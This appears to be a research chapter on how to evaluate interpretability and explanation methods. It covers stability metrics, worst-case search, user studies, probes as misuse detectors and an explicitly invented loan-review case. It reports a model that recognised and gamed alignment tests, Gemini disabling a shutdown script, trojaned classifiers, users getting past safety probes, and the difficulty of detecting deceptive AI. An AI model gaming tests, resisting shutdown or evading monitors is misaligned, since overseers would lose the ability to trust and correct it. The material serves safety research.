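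Their argument comes partly from experience. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved the tradeoff between reconstruction error and sparsity, but they could not say what a lower error meant for anything they wanted to do, or how low it would have to be. They learned more from trying to use the autoencoders on tasks, because the results could prove them wrong, as happened with their prediction about unfamiliar data.

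The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is their main example of success. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. When the auditors subtracted the steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The auditors showed that the 0% was misleading even though they had a very incomplete account of how the model recognised a test.

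Proxy tasks can also test understanding. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and another group tried to discover it. Researchers can also predict how a model will respond to a change and then make the change. Nanda and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it shutdown took precedence over everything else, it always complied.

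Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task carries over to new conditions only if the evidence rules out other internal explanations for the success. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this in their own warning against optimising too hard for a proxy. They imagine a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark but fail on a model that deceives without saying so. Whether the detector recognises deception or only admissions, it would get the same score on that benchmark, so the score can't show which it recognises. A researcher could instead test the detector on lies without any admission and on honest answers in which the model discusses lying. A detector that recognises only admissions would miss the lies and might raise false alarms on the honest answers.

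The Gemini result also has more than one possible explanation. A confused model would obey the clearer instruction, but so might one that wanted to keep running but would not defy an unambiguous order. With Claude, the rate may have risen to 8% because the model stopped recognising the tests, or because changing its activations made it behave worse in general. Nanda and colleagues say that distinguishing these causes is a central difficulty. One check would be to subtract random vectors of the same size, which should raise the rate less if the loss of recognition was the cause.

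Joshi and colleagues argue that not every purpose requires a complete or unique account. In their view, a probe used only for classification requires activations in which the classes are separable, steering requires the right group of dimensions, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires the right individual units. They also give mathematical conditions that guarantee a method will recover the right variables. For example, the data must include cases where sentiment changes and topic doesn't. If the two always change together, no method can distinguish them using those data.

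They say that this approach makes the failure of sparse autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data predictable. They wrote this after the failure was known, so it supports the approach less than a prediction made beforehand would have. The guarantees also hold only if their assumptions do, and checking those assumptions on a future model may be as hard as checking whether a proxy task still represents the goal.

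One commenter on the post objected to practical tests for a different reason, arguing that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should work this way. They ask only that exploration end with a test that could show the idea to be wrong, which is compatible with what Joshi and colleagues want.

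## Testing whether an explanation method can be relied on

Someone who calls an explanation method reliable may mean that it gives the same explanation when nothing relevant has changed, or that it will reveal a fault in the model if there is one. These claims need different tests, because a method can be consistent and still miss faults. To test for consistency, researchers vary the input, the run or the model in ways that shouldn't matter and compare the explanations. To test whether the method reveals faults, they need models with known faults and users who don't know what the faults are.

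### An index of stability

Consistency is the subject of the Explanation Reliability Index, which Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose as a general measure. An explanation E(x) is here a list of importance scores for the input x. The researcher makes many small changes τ that should not matter, recomputes the explanation after each one, and averages its distance d from the original:

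D(x) = average over τ of d(E(x), E(τ(x)))

index = 1 / (1 + D(x))

If the explanation always stays the same, the average distance D is 0 and the index is 1. The index is 0.5 when D is 1 and 0.2 when D is 4. Four requirements, which Sengupta and colleagues call axioms, determine which changes to try.

| The explanation should stay nearly the same when | Example |
|---|---|
| The input changes slightly | A sensor reading contains a little noise |
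| Two features carry the same information and the researcher merges them | The data give temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit |
| The model changes slightly | Training continues for a few more steps |
| The population of inputs shifts slightly | The data come from a later month |

A further version, for data that form a sequence, compares the explanations of neighbouring time steps.

Sengupta and colleagues applied the index to models of brain recordings, phone sensor data, Norwegian electricity demand and small photographs. They report widespread instability in SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, and name redundant features as a dominant cause. When they duplicated one measurement in a set of sensor data, Integrated Gradients scored the original 0.42 and the copy 0.40.

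The index compares the original feature's score before the merger with the merged feature's score afterwards, so it can penalize a method for dividing credit between the two copies. But the model may use both copies, in which case dividing the credit describes it correctly.

Some of the published figures are also hard to interpret. Only MCIR, which Sengupta and colleagues developed, has perfect results throughout, and its distance is zero by construction. One of SHAP's distances is −0.29, although a distance cannot be negative. Explanations made of random numbers changed less between neighbouring time steps than those from SHAP, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT on all three datasets in the main comparison. For electricity demand, the average distance was 0.006 for random numbers and 0.95 for Integrated Gradients.

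Differences of scale may be part of the reason. If a method reports importance as proportions and D is 0.1, the index is 0.91. Reporting the same scores as percentages multiplies D by 100, and the index falls to 0.09. Sengupta and colleagues found similar rankings of methods with three kinds of distance, one of which ignores scale, but this does not explain the low figure for random numbers. Anyone comparing methods with the index should first put their scores on a common scale and check that random explanations do badly.

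### An explanation that never changes

A method could give "Posting" a score of 0.5, "Host" 0.3 and "Re" 0.2 for every message and every classifier. Its explanations would never change, so it would get a perfect index of 1 without using information about any model.

Sengupta and colleagues included a constant explanation like this in one experiment. They measured each method's usefulness by training a simple model on only its top-ranked features and calculating how much of the variation in the outcome that model explained.

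| Method | Index across time steps | Variation explained by its top features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.21 | 87% |
| Explanation that depends only on the label | 0.63 | 73% |
| Average explanation, used for every input | 1.00 | 23% |
| Constant explanation | 1.00 | 0% |

They conclude that stability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The constant explanation shows that it is not sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary is harder to reconcile with this table, where the most useful method is the least stable. Some changes in an explanation are also correct. Electricity demand may depend mostly on temperature at one hour and on the previous day's demand at another, and a faithful explanation has to change when the model's reliance on them changes.

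A stability score therefore doesn't measure faithfulness, which needs a separate test. The index is also an average, and Sengupta and colleagues say it describes typical variation, not the worst case. Suppose a distance of 1 means a completely different explanation. A method whose explanation changes in only one variation out of 100, but changes completely, has an index of 0.99, and so does one whose explanation moves by 0.01 every time.

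### Searching for the worst case

A user who might face deliberate manipulation needs to know how much an explanation can change, and testing random variations is a poor way to find out. In *SAFARI*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) searched for two kinds of failure in heatmaps. In the first, a tiny change to an image alters the heatmap but not the model's label. In the second, a tiny change makes the model give a wrong label but hardly alters the heatmap, so a person reading the heatmap gets no warning.

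Their search imitates evolution. It starts with 1,000 slightly altered copies of an image and favours those whose heatmaps differ most from the original's. It then combines pairs of these copies, adds small random changes and repeats the process 500 times. For comparison, Huang and colleagues drew the same total number of altered copies at random. The table gives the largest difference each approach found between heatmaps with the same label, as a mean squared difference averaged over 100 images.

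| Images | Random sampling | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.271 | 1.549 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.589 | 42.436 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.013 | 3.204 |

On the faces, half a million random samples per image understated the possible change by a factor of almost 250. The search may also miss the worst case, so its result is only a lower bound on the largest possible change. It can refute a claim that an explanation never changes by more than a given amount, but failing to find a larger change does not prove the claim.

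Huang and colleagues also estimated how often random changes cause a failure. In one test on digits, about 1 altered copy in 200,000 kept its label but had a heatmap whose correlation with the original was below 0.4. Direct sampling would have needed about 11 million copies for the required precision. They used 15,000 by splitting the rare event into a series of more common ones, each of which can be estimated from a modest sample. For example, if 1 copy in 10 has a correlation below 0.8, 1 in 10 of those is below 0.6, and 1 in 10 of those is below 0.4, then the overall rate is 1 in 1,000.

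The rate depends on which changes the researcher samples. Huang and colleagues treated every small change within a fixed limit as equally likely, but real camera noise follows a different pattern. A hospital or car manufacturer therefore cannot use their figure to estimate how often heatmaps will fail in use.

No explanation method did best against both kinds of failure. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients were the most stable when the label stayed the same, and Guided Backpropagation and gradient multiplied by input were the least stable. Stability also depended on the model. After Huang and colleagues trained a face classifier to resist manipulated images, the lowest correlation they could find between heatmaps with the same label rose from 0.08 to 0.55, though the classifier lost some accuracy. An evaluator who finds an unstable heatmap should therefore repeat the test on a more robust model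 before attributing the instability to the method.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

A bank that replaces its credit model with another of similar accuracy may expect applicants who get the same decision to get the same explanation. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, tested this expectation on 24 datasets with five kinds of model. Four combined many decision trees, and the fifth was logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum. The models' average accuracies ranged from 79% to 83%.

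The study used only test cases for which all five models gave the same output, about 68% of the total. For each pair of models, it compared how SHAP ranked the features. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression.

The differences often affected the top-ranked features. In a case study on predicting income, SHAP consistently ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest for XGBoost (one of the tree models). For logistic regression, the top features were education, sex and age. Someone checking for sex discrimination might investigate the second model but not the first, even where their outputs were identical.

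These results count against a broader claim auditors might make, that the explanation of one accurate model's decision shows why any accurate model would reach it. They do not show that SHAP is wrong about either model, since faithful explanations should differ when the models do.

Thackshanaramana proposes a score, R, to find the cases where the choice of model matters most. R is the average rank correlation over all pairs of models that agree on a case. The study calculated R from four models and checked whether the fifth had a similar explanation. It did in 89.2% of cases with R above 0.7 and in 34.1% of cases with R below 0.5. Neither figure is the rate at which two kinds of model agree in general. Thackshanaramana chose the thresholds using the same datasets, so R may predict less well elsewhere. A company that has trained only one model cannot calculate R.

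The paper also attributes the disagreement to the type of model. In its main experiment on this, two XGBoost models with different random seeds had identical rankings, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of only 0.37. But XGBoost makes no random choices that matter under its default settings, so the two seeds probably produced the same model. Neural networks of the same type fell below the 0.5 threshold in 34% of comparisons, not far from the 40% to 49% for models of different types.

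Thackshanaramana also used a different version of SHAP for each kind of model. When Thackshanaramana used LIME on five of the datasets, the gap between tree pairs and mixed pairs shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. There is good evidence that models can agree on the output and differ in their explanations, but much weaker evidence for the cause.

### Faults the user does not already suspect

An explanation can expose a fault only if someone looks at the right input and recognises the problem. The newsgroup heatmap met both conditions. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, so a developer reading heatmaps for ten such messages would have a 92% chance of seeing the word at least once. If a cue occurred in one input out of 200, she would have only a 22% chance of seeing it in 50 heatmaps.

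Many demonstrations avoid this difficulty because the researcher already knows the fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the user does not know the fault. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate the bones' age category. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as false cues.

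To check whether a model had learned a cue, the researchers added the cue to images without it and counted how often the output switched to the class associated with the cue. They called a model faulty if the output switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. They then compared explanations in three ways.

| Question | Comparison | What a high similarity means |
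|---|---|---|
| Does the method show a known cue? | Faulty model's explanation of an image with the cue, and a map that marks only the cue | The method finds the cue |
| Would a user notice a fault from ordinary images? | Explanations of images without the cue, from a faulty and a normal model | The user gets no warning |
| Could the method raise a false alarm? | Explanations of images with the cue, from a normal and a faulty model | The normal model may look faulty |

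When the researchers knew the cue, heatmaps and a method based on named concepts could detect the tag and the stripes, but were less effective for the blurred background. None of the methods could conclusively detect the fault when the researchers examined only ordinary images. Heatmaps also sometimes falsely suggested that a model relied on a cue.

Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier. They saw heatmaps, concept scores, the most influential training images, or only the classifier's outputs. The researchers told one group about possible false cues but not the other.

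No kind of explanation helped the uninformed group detect the fault. Only the concept scores helped the informed group, and only for visible cues. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend these methods for confirming a suspicion. A user who suspects that the hospital tag affects a particular output class should run the method for that class on images that contain the tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes the more hopeful claim that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It also compares explanations from models that rely on a false cue with explanations from models that do not. If the two sets differ, the explanations contain information about the fault. But a developer usually has no sound copy of her model to compare it with, so she may be unable to use that information. A researcher who claims that a method alerts people to unknown faults still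 needs to test it with people who have only one model.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, traces part of the problem to how researchers choose their examples. If they publish a method's clearest pictures, others will develop methods that do well in the best case. He argues that a reliable tool has to do well in the average or worst case, and that researchers should test it on a useful task.

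In one test, researchers planted 12 trojans in image classifiers. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a model give a wrong output whenever a certain trigger appears. The researchers used nine methods to generate images that might reveal the triggers, then asked people to identify each trigger from a list. Even with the better methods, people chose correctly less than half of the time on average. They did best with all nine methods together.

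Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than finding it in a real search, where nobody supplies it. The average also can't show whether a method reveals every trigger to some users or only some triggers to all users, so researchers should report success for each trigger.

### Probes as detectors

A program can also use a probe to monitor a model for faults or misuse, which takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations that the probe reads. The claim that a probe works as a detector is more modest than a claim about the model's mechanism, because the probe only has to keep recognising the property in the cases that arise in practice, whether or not the model uses that property.

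Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to recognise because they closely resemble ordinary questions about defending computers. Probes trained on short texts did not generalise well to very long ones, and training on long texts raised the cost of training more than tenfold.

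One cause is that a simple probe averages the scores it produces at each position in a text, so a relevant passage contributes less to the average as the text around it gets longer. Kramár and colleagues developed designs that use the highest scores instead, and these worked better on long texts. Handling other changes, such as conversations with several turns, required more varied training data as well as the new designs.

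Their evaluation is a good example of matching the test to a claim of reliability. They kept long texts out of the training data and measured errors separately on nine test sets. Four sets of harmless requests, including some chosen because they resembled attacks, measured how often the probe raised false alarms. Five sets of harmful requests measured how often it missed them. A single overall accuracy figure could have hidden the probe's failure on long texts.

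They also combined a probe with a language model. The probe classifies cases where its score is very high or very low, and the language model classifies the rest. When the probe passed 8% of cases to the language model, the combination had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though the uncertainty in these estimates is large. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

The improvements did not significantly reduce how often people got past the probe by adapting their requests. Kramár and colleagues cite research suggesting that preventing such attacks may be impossible. Their results therefore support a claim about the kinds of text they tested, but not that the probe will stop a determined attacker.

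### Accuracy when faults are rare

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when the event it looks for is rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would correctly flag 95 harmful ones and wrongly flag 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

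| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The detector classifies 989,996 requests correctly, so it is 99.0% accurate, but only 95 of its 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are true. A detector that never raised an alarm would misclassify only the 100 harmful requests. It would be 99.99% accurate, so anyone choosing between the two on accuracy would pick it, even though it would catch no harmful requests.

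The share of alarms that are true, called precision, is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of requests that are harmful, r is the share of those that the detector catches (its recall), and f is its false alarm rate. Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. With π at 0.5, the same detector has a precision of 99%. Both figures are correct, but only the one calculated with the real value of π tells a company what its staff will find when they investigate the alarms.

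For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector is at least that good would take about 32,000 harmless test cases without a false alarm. A test set of 1,000 is too small to distinguish this detector from one whose alarms are true only a few percent of the time.

Low precision may be acceptable if the next step takes little effort. Suppose a second detector reviews every alarm. It has the same recall and false alarm rate as the first, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. It would confirm about 90 of the true alarms and 100 of the false ones, raising precision from under 1% to 47%. If both detectors made the same mistakes, the second would confirm all 9,999 false alarms and leave precision unchanged. A claim about two detectors used in sequence therefore has to be tested on the pair,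 because their separate error rates don't determine how often they fail together.

### Whether interpretability can give high reliability

The hardest fault to detect may be deception, in which an AI system behaves well under observation while pursuing other aims. Some researchers see interpretability as the way to detect it. They argue that a deceptive system's internal computation would be much harder to fake than its statements. Neel Nanda once held this view, but in 2025 he argued that interpretability is unlikely to detect deception with high reliability.

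He thinks the usual argument is right about the weaknesses of judging a system by its behaviour but overlooks equally serious weaknesses in interpretability. Current tools leave errors and miss features, and researchers have no correct answer to check the results against. A model may also contain many rare, odd rules and special cases that no simple explanation covers, and a capable system might learn to make its computation hard to read.

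Nanda's most important point for evaluation is that, although finding signs of deception is informative, a researcher who finds none may have missed them. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1 deceptive system in 1,000, she would have to test it on about 3,000 such systems without a miss. Researchers can train models to deceive for such a test, but systems that become deceptive in another way may differ internally.

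Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead, because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Nanda has the same doubt about every method of checking systems far more intelligent than people, and he is unsure how far automated research might change that.

Nanda still wants the research to continue, with interpretability as one of several defences. A probe that takes little compute could run on every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a slower check. Even an inaccurate probe would help if it caught cases the other checks missed, which is the condition of independent errors from the example with two detectors.

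Other researchers disputed parts of this. One argued that people who understood 99.9% of a model would not need to prove a negative, because they could run only the part they understood. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they describe. Nanda added that a reconstruction of a model's activations could include information that nobody had understood. If researchers had an explanation of 99.9% of a model, they could test the proposal by running only the explained part and seeing what it could still do.

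Another objection is that behavioural methods may look better in experiments than they will in practice. Companies train their products heavily to appear friendly, which may make the products' answers to questions about hidden goals less informative than those of models researchers build for a study. If so, internal and behavioural methods could compare differently on commercial systems, and a researcher would have to test both on models trained this way.

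In another reply in the discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a commenter proposes using interpretability to check whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation. This could matter if future systems reason in a form that people cannot read. The commenter accepts that current methods are noisy and that a system might defeat them. Such a check would need the same evidence as any other detector, including its rates of misses and false alarms on models whose computation the researchers already know.

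## Planning and reporting an evaluation: a worked example

The following case and its results are invented. A lender uses a model that reads loan applications and recommends approving or refusing each one. The lender forbids its models to rely on an applicant's gender, age, marital status or ethnicity. A supplier offers a tool that highlights the fields of an application that most influenced the recommendation. The supplier claims that the tool lets reviewers reliably notice when the model uses a forbidden cue.

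### Fixing the claim

The lender defines "reliably" to mean that at least 90% of reviewers notice each forbidden cue when a model uses it. It applies this threshold to each cue separately because an applicant refused over ethnicity is not helped by the tool's success with gender. It also requires that no more than 10% of reviewers report a forbidden cue when a model uses none.

The full claim is then that when a model trained on this lender's records uses gender, age, marital status or a stand-in for ethnicity, at least 90% of the lender's reviewers who have the tool will name that cue, and at most 10% will report such a cue in a model that uses none of them.

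### Choosing the reviewers and planting the cues

The claim is about the lender's reviewers, so they should take part. Each reviewer judges eight models. For each model, they read 20 applications and the model's recommendation on each, then say whether the model uses a forbidden cue and, if so, which one. They know the lender's rules, as they would at work, but not how many of the models break them.

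The four cues should differ in how easy they are to recognise. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar study in which 350 people predicted whether borrowers would repay on time. Some saw a model that used gender, and others saw one that used the borrower's university, which indicated gender indirectly if it was a women's college. Explanations helped people recognise the unfairness in the first case but not in the second. The loan study in this example therefore plants gender, age and marital status directly, and uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity.

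The researcher plants a cue by changing the training records so that repayment depends on it. Goyal and colleagues assigned genders so that women had two on-time loans for every three late ones, and men had the reverse. To confirm that the model learned the cue, the researcher then has to change only that field and check whether the model's score changes.

The evaluation needs to measure the direction in which the score moves as well as how often the recommendation flips. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), a network learned to tell apart two kinds of invented animal. Changing the blocks' shape, a planted cue, flipped 3.9% of its answers, and changing the background, which had no connection to the answer, flipped 2.6%. The direction of the change distinguished the cue from the background much better. A straight line explained 31% of the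 variation in the network's score when the shape changed, but less than 1% when the background did. In the loan study, changing "female" to "male" should move the score in the same direction in most applications.

Loan models of this kind train quickly, so the researcher can train a new copy for each reviewer. That way, the result will not depend on the quirks of a single copy.

Four of the eight models are clean. Without them, a reviewer could get a perfect detection rate by calling every model biased. Goyal and colleagues used only biased models, so their study cannot show whether explanations also make people suspect fair ones. The clean models must still receive applications that list gender and the other cues, because a tool may highlight a field that the model does not use. Adebayo and colleagues found this with X-rays that carried a hospital tag. They measured how similar each heatmap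 was to a map marking only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. Heatmaps from models that used the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, but those from models that did not use it still scored 0.46 to 0.61.

### Adding two comparison groups

Reviewers might catch a biased model even without the tool, for instance by comparing its recommendations for men and women, so a second group sees the same applications and recommendations without highlights. It can be hard for an explanation method to outperform this kind of baseline. In a study by Sixt and colleagues, people who saw only images sorted by the network's output were right 81% of the time about whether an attribute mattered. People who saw how an image would have to change to get a different answer scored 84.5%, which was not significantly better. People who saw concepts extracted from the network scored 32%.

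A third group sees random highlights, to test whether any highlighting would help, perhaps by making people read more carefully. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a similar placebo, a written explanation from a different case. People answered 45.0% of questions correctly with no written explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one. These differences were not significant, but the right explanation made people significantly more confident.

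Highlights copied from another loan application would be a poor placebo for the tool. A model that relies on gender probably does so for most applicants, so the copied highlights would often mark the gender field too. The researcher should instead highlight fields at random, matching the real highlights in number and colour.

The same reasoning applies to experiments without people. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) examines whether language models use a cue again when they explain an answer that the cue had influenced. In one model, changing the activations along a direction fitted to the cue had a large effect, clearly greater than that of a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect. If the random direction had been the only comparison, most of the effect would have looked specific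 to the cue.

### Sample size and decision rule

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies and found that 88% gave no reason for their sample size. About 68% drew at least one conclusion about people or users in general, though some of these papers may have been more careful elsewhere.

Suppose each group has 200 reviewers and each reviewer judges one model for each cue, giving 200 trials per cue. The decision rule can follow *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026), which compared a confidence interval with a threshold to reach its verdicts. For each cue, the result supports the claim if the whole 95% interval is above 90%, refutes it if the whole interval is below 90%, and is inconclusive if the interval includes 90%. With 200 trials, 189 or more detections support the claim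 and 170 or fewer refute it.

The researcher can now calculate how often a good tool would pass. If reviewers' true detection rate for a cue were 97%, the tool would pass on that cue about 98% of the time. At a true rate of 95%, it would pass on each cue only about 70% of the time, and on all four only about a quarter of the time if the results were independent. A supplier who expects 95% should pay for a larger study. A pilot helps with these calculations because the required sample size depends heavily on the task. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) calculated from its own benchmark results that comparing six conditions would need a sample of 154 on one dataset and 22,395 on another.

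The rule assumes independent trials. To recruit fewer people, the researcher might have 50 reviewers judge four models for each cue. Someone who misses the postcode once will probably miss it again, so 200 such trials contain less information than 200 trials from different people. The equivalent number of independent trials is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of trials, m is the number of trials per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between two trials by the same reviewer. If ρ is 0.3, the 200 trials are worth about 105. A detection rate of 50% is then uncertain by about 10 points either way instead of 7. For a detection rate of 95%, the lower end of the interval falls from 91% to about 89%, so the same percentage no longer passes.

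Statistical corrections for this are routine. Goyal and colleagues included a term for each participant when comparing the same people's answers at two stages. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), an experiment on reporting illegal content, grouped the errors by participant.

### Publishing the plan in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes a template in which researchers specify the main outcome, the statistical test, the decision rule and the grounds for excluding responses. They also report how many versions they tried in pilots.

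Each of these choices can change a verdict. If 180 of 200 reviewers name marital status, the result is inconclusive. If the researcher then drops ten reviewers who missed it, saying that they misunderstood the instructions, the count becomes 180 of 190 and the tool passes. Sixt and colleagues excluded a larger share in their main study, removing 48 of the 240 people who completed it after two annotators had read the written answers for signs of serious misunderstanding.

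Most evidence that preregistration works comes from psychology and related fields. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project that repeated published studies, 97% of which had reported statistically significant results. Only 36% of the repeats did. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as we would expect if a fixed plan prevents selective reporting. But researchers who choose to preregister may be more careful in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preregistration.

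AI research venues did not require preregistration in 2025, according to *Reproducibility* (2025), and the evidence from interpretability consists of individual studies. Sixt and colleagues preregistered a comparison of overall accuracy and found no significant benefit from showing how an image would have to change. These explanations did help people recognise a colour cue (82% against 59%), but Sixt and colleagues said they had not preregistered the tests for single attributes. Readers therefore know that the colour result is tentative and needs another study.

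Richards preregistered the prediction that a measure of how much a model's activation space twists would be larger along directions from active sparse autoencoder units, but it was smaller. Because he had already fixed and published the rule for judging the result, he could not easily have presented it as a success. Preregistration did not explain the reversal, for which Richards lists several possible causes, including distortion in the measurement.

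### The sentence the results support

The loan study gives these results, with 200 reviewers in each group.

| What reviewers had to notice | Real highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 98% | 70% | 69% |
| Age | 97% | 66% | 64% |
| Marital status | 95% | 58% | 59% |
| Postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity | 50% | 46% | 48% |
| Average of the four | 85% | 60% | 60% |
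| False alarms on clean models | 5% | 6% | 5% |

The results support this statement: "With the tool, at least 95% of reviewers noticed when a model used gender, age or marital status, compared with at most 70% of reviewers who had random highlights or no highlights. Only 50% of reviewers with the tool noticed when a model used postcode (95% confidence interval 43% to 57%)."

The results do not support the claim "Reviewers with the tool reliably notice when the model uses a forbidden cue." The result for postcode refutes it under the rule the researcher set in advance. The results also do not support "The tool lets reviewers notice forbidden cues 85% of the time," because that claim assumes the four cues are equally common in practice. If half of the lender's faulty models relied on postcode and the rest were divided equally among the other cues, the figure would be about 73%. Sixt and colleagues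 had a similar result in their first study, where people's judgements were correct 73% of the time on average but only 49% of the time for the colour cue.

For postcode, the tool's advantage over random highlights is 4 points, plus or minus about 10. The researcher should say that the study did not establish a benefit for this cue but did not rule out a small one.

Suppose the group with random highlights had also scored 98%, 97%, 95% and 50%, while the group without highlights scored as before. The sentence would become, "Highlighting helped reviewers notice when a model used gender, age or marital status, but random highlights helped as much as the tool's." The detection rates would still hold for reviewers who have the tool, but the supplier could no longer attribute them to the tool's ability to find the fields that matter to the model. The lender could get the same benefit from a program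 that highlights fields at random. If the group without highlights had scored equally well too, the study would show no benefit from highlighting.

The results also do not show that the lender's decisions would be fairer. In Goyal and colleagues' study, explanations made people better at recognising that a model was unfair to women, but people who saw explanations accepted fewer female applicants than people who did not. To claim that explanations make its decisions fairer, the lender would have to measure how fair those decisions are.

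### Documenting the metric

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) propose a standard form for any study that introduces a metric for explanation quality, in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*. They examined eleven surveys of the field and found that researchers often introduce metrics without saying which property the metrics measure or when the results are valid. The form has four sections, covering the metric's identity, scope, validation, and relationship to other metrics. One field records the level of evaluation, using Doshi-Velez and Kim's three categories.

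A shortened card for the loan study's main metric might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metric | Lowest detection rate over the planted cues |
| Target property | Usefulness for noticing forbidden cues |
| Level of evaluation | Application-grounded, with the lender's own reviewers |
| Context | Small loan models; highlights on single applications |
| Assumptions | Each faulty model uses its planted cue; planted cues resemble those that arise by accident; trials are independent |
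| Validation evidence | One study; no repeat with new reviewers or with faults found in real models |
| Gaming risk | A tool that always highlights gender, age, marital status and postcode, whatever the model uses |
| Known failure cases | With few trials, chance pulls the lowest of four rates down; very obvious cues need no tool |
| Disagreement with other metrics | If the average is high and the lowest rate is low, follow the lowest rate, because the claim covers every cue |
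| Limitations | Does not cover other cues or the fairness of decisions |

The most useful field here is gaming risk, which records how a method could score well without improving the property of interest. This risk is why the study must report false alarms as well as detection.

Gipiškis and Kurasova fill in their own card for the deletion test, which is scored by the area under the curve of the model's output. A faithful explanation normally gives a small area, but their card lists a high score as good, which could confuse anyone comparing published scores. Adding a field that states whether higher or lower scores are better would improve the card.

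They present the card as a minimum standard and report no test of whether it improves research. The card describes a metric, not a study, so it has no place for the sample size, the comparison groups or the claim the researchers want to defend. Those belong in the preregistered plan.

### Cost and cheaper tests

If each reviewer needs 90 minutes, the three groups together need 900 hours. Sixt and colleagues paid online participants an average of £11.45 an hour, and at that rate the loan study would cost about £10,300. Professional reviewers at £30 an hour would cost £27,000. Sixt and colleagues spent about £5,000 on their whole project, including pilots and software licences, and estimated that comparing one kind of explanation with their simple baseline would cost about £1,400.

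The supplier could instead run a test without people, training the same faulty models and counting how often the tool ranks the planted cue among its top three fields. This takes only computing time and could support the claim "In models trained to use one of these four cues, the tool ranked that cue in its top three for 99% of applications." Many buyers would find that useful, and the test would serve the supplier better than a user study too small to support any claim.

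Measuring how often the tool highlights postcode also helps to interpret the reviewers' results. If the tool highlights postcode in 99% of applications and half of the reviewers still miss the problem, they probably don't realise that postcode can stand in for ethnicity. The lender could then tell them. When Goyal and colleagues told people that the model was biased and which universities were linked to gender, more of them recognised the indirect bias. If the tool rarely highlights postcode, the supplier has to improve it before it is worth paying for reviewers.

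A supplier who still wants to make the broad claim should start with the cue on which the method is most likely to fail, since failure on one cue refutes the claim. Fifty reviewers could each judge one model that uses postcode and one clean model in about half an hour, which would cost less than £300 at £11.45 an hour. If 25 noticed the cue, the 95% interval would run from about 37% to 63%, far below 90%, and the supplier could narrow the claim without paying for the full study. If nearly all noticed it, the full study would still be necessary.

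### The least evidence for each kind of claim

A reader of a finished paper can compare its main claim with the following table. Each entry gives the minimum evidence needed, and broader claims need the same evidence across more models, inputs or people.

| Claim | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| One method scores higher than another on a metric | Both methods tested on the same models and inputs, with the metric's assumptions stated |
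| The explanation shows what the output depended on | Changes to the input or model that the explanation predicts better than a random one does |
| A property can be read from the activations | A probe's accuracy on new data, compared with its accuracy on a network with random weights |
| The model uses the property | A change to the activations with a larger effect than the same procedure fitted to scrambled labels |
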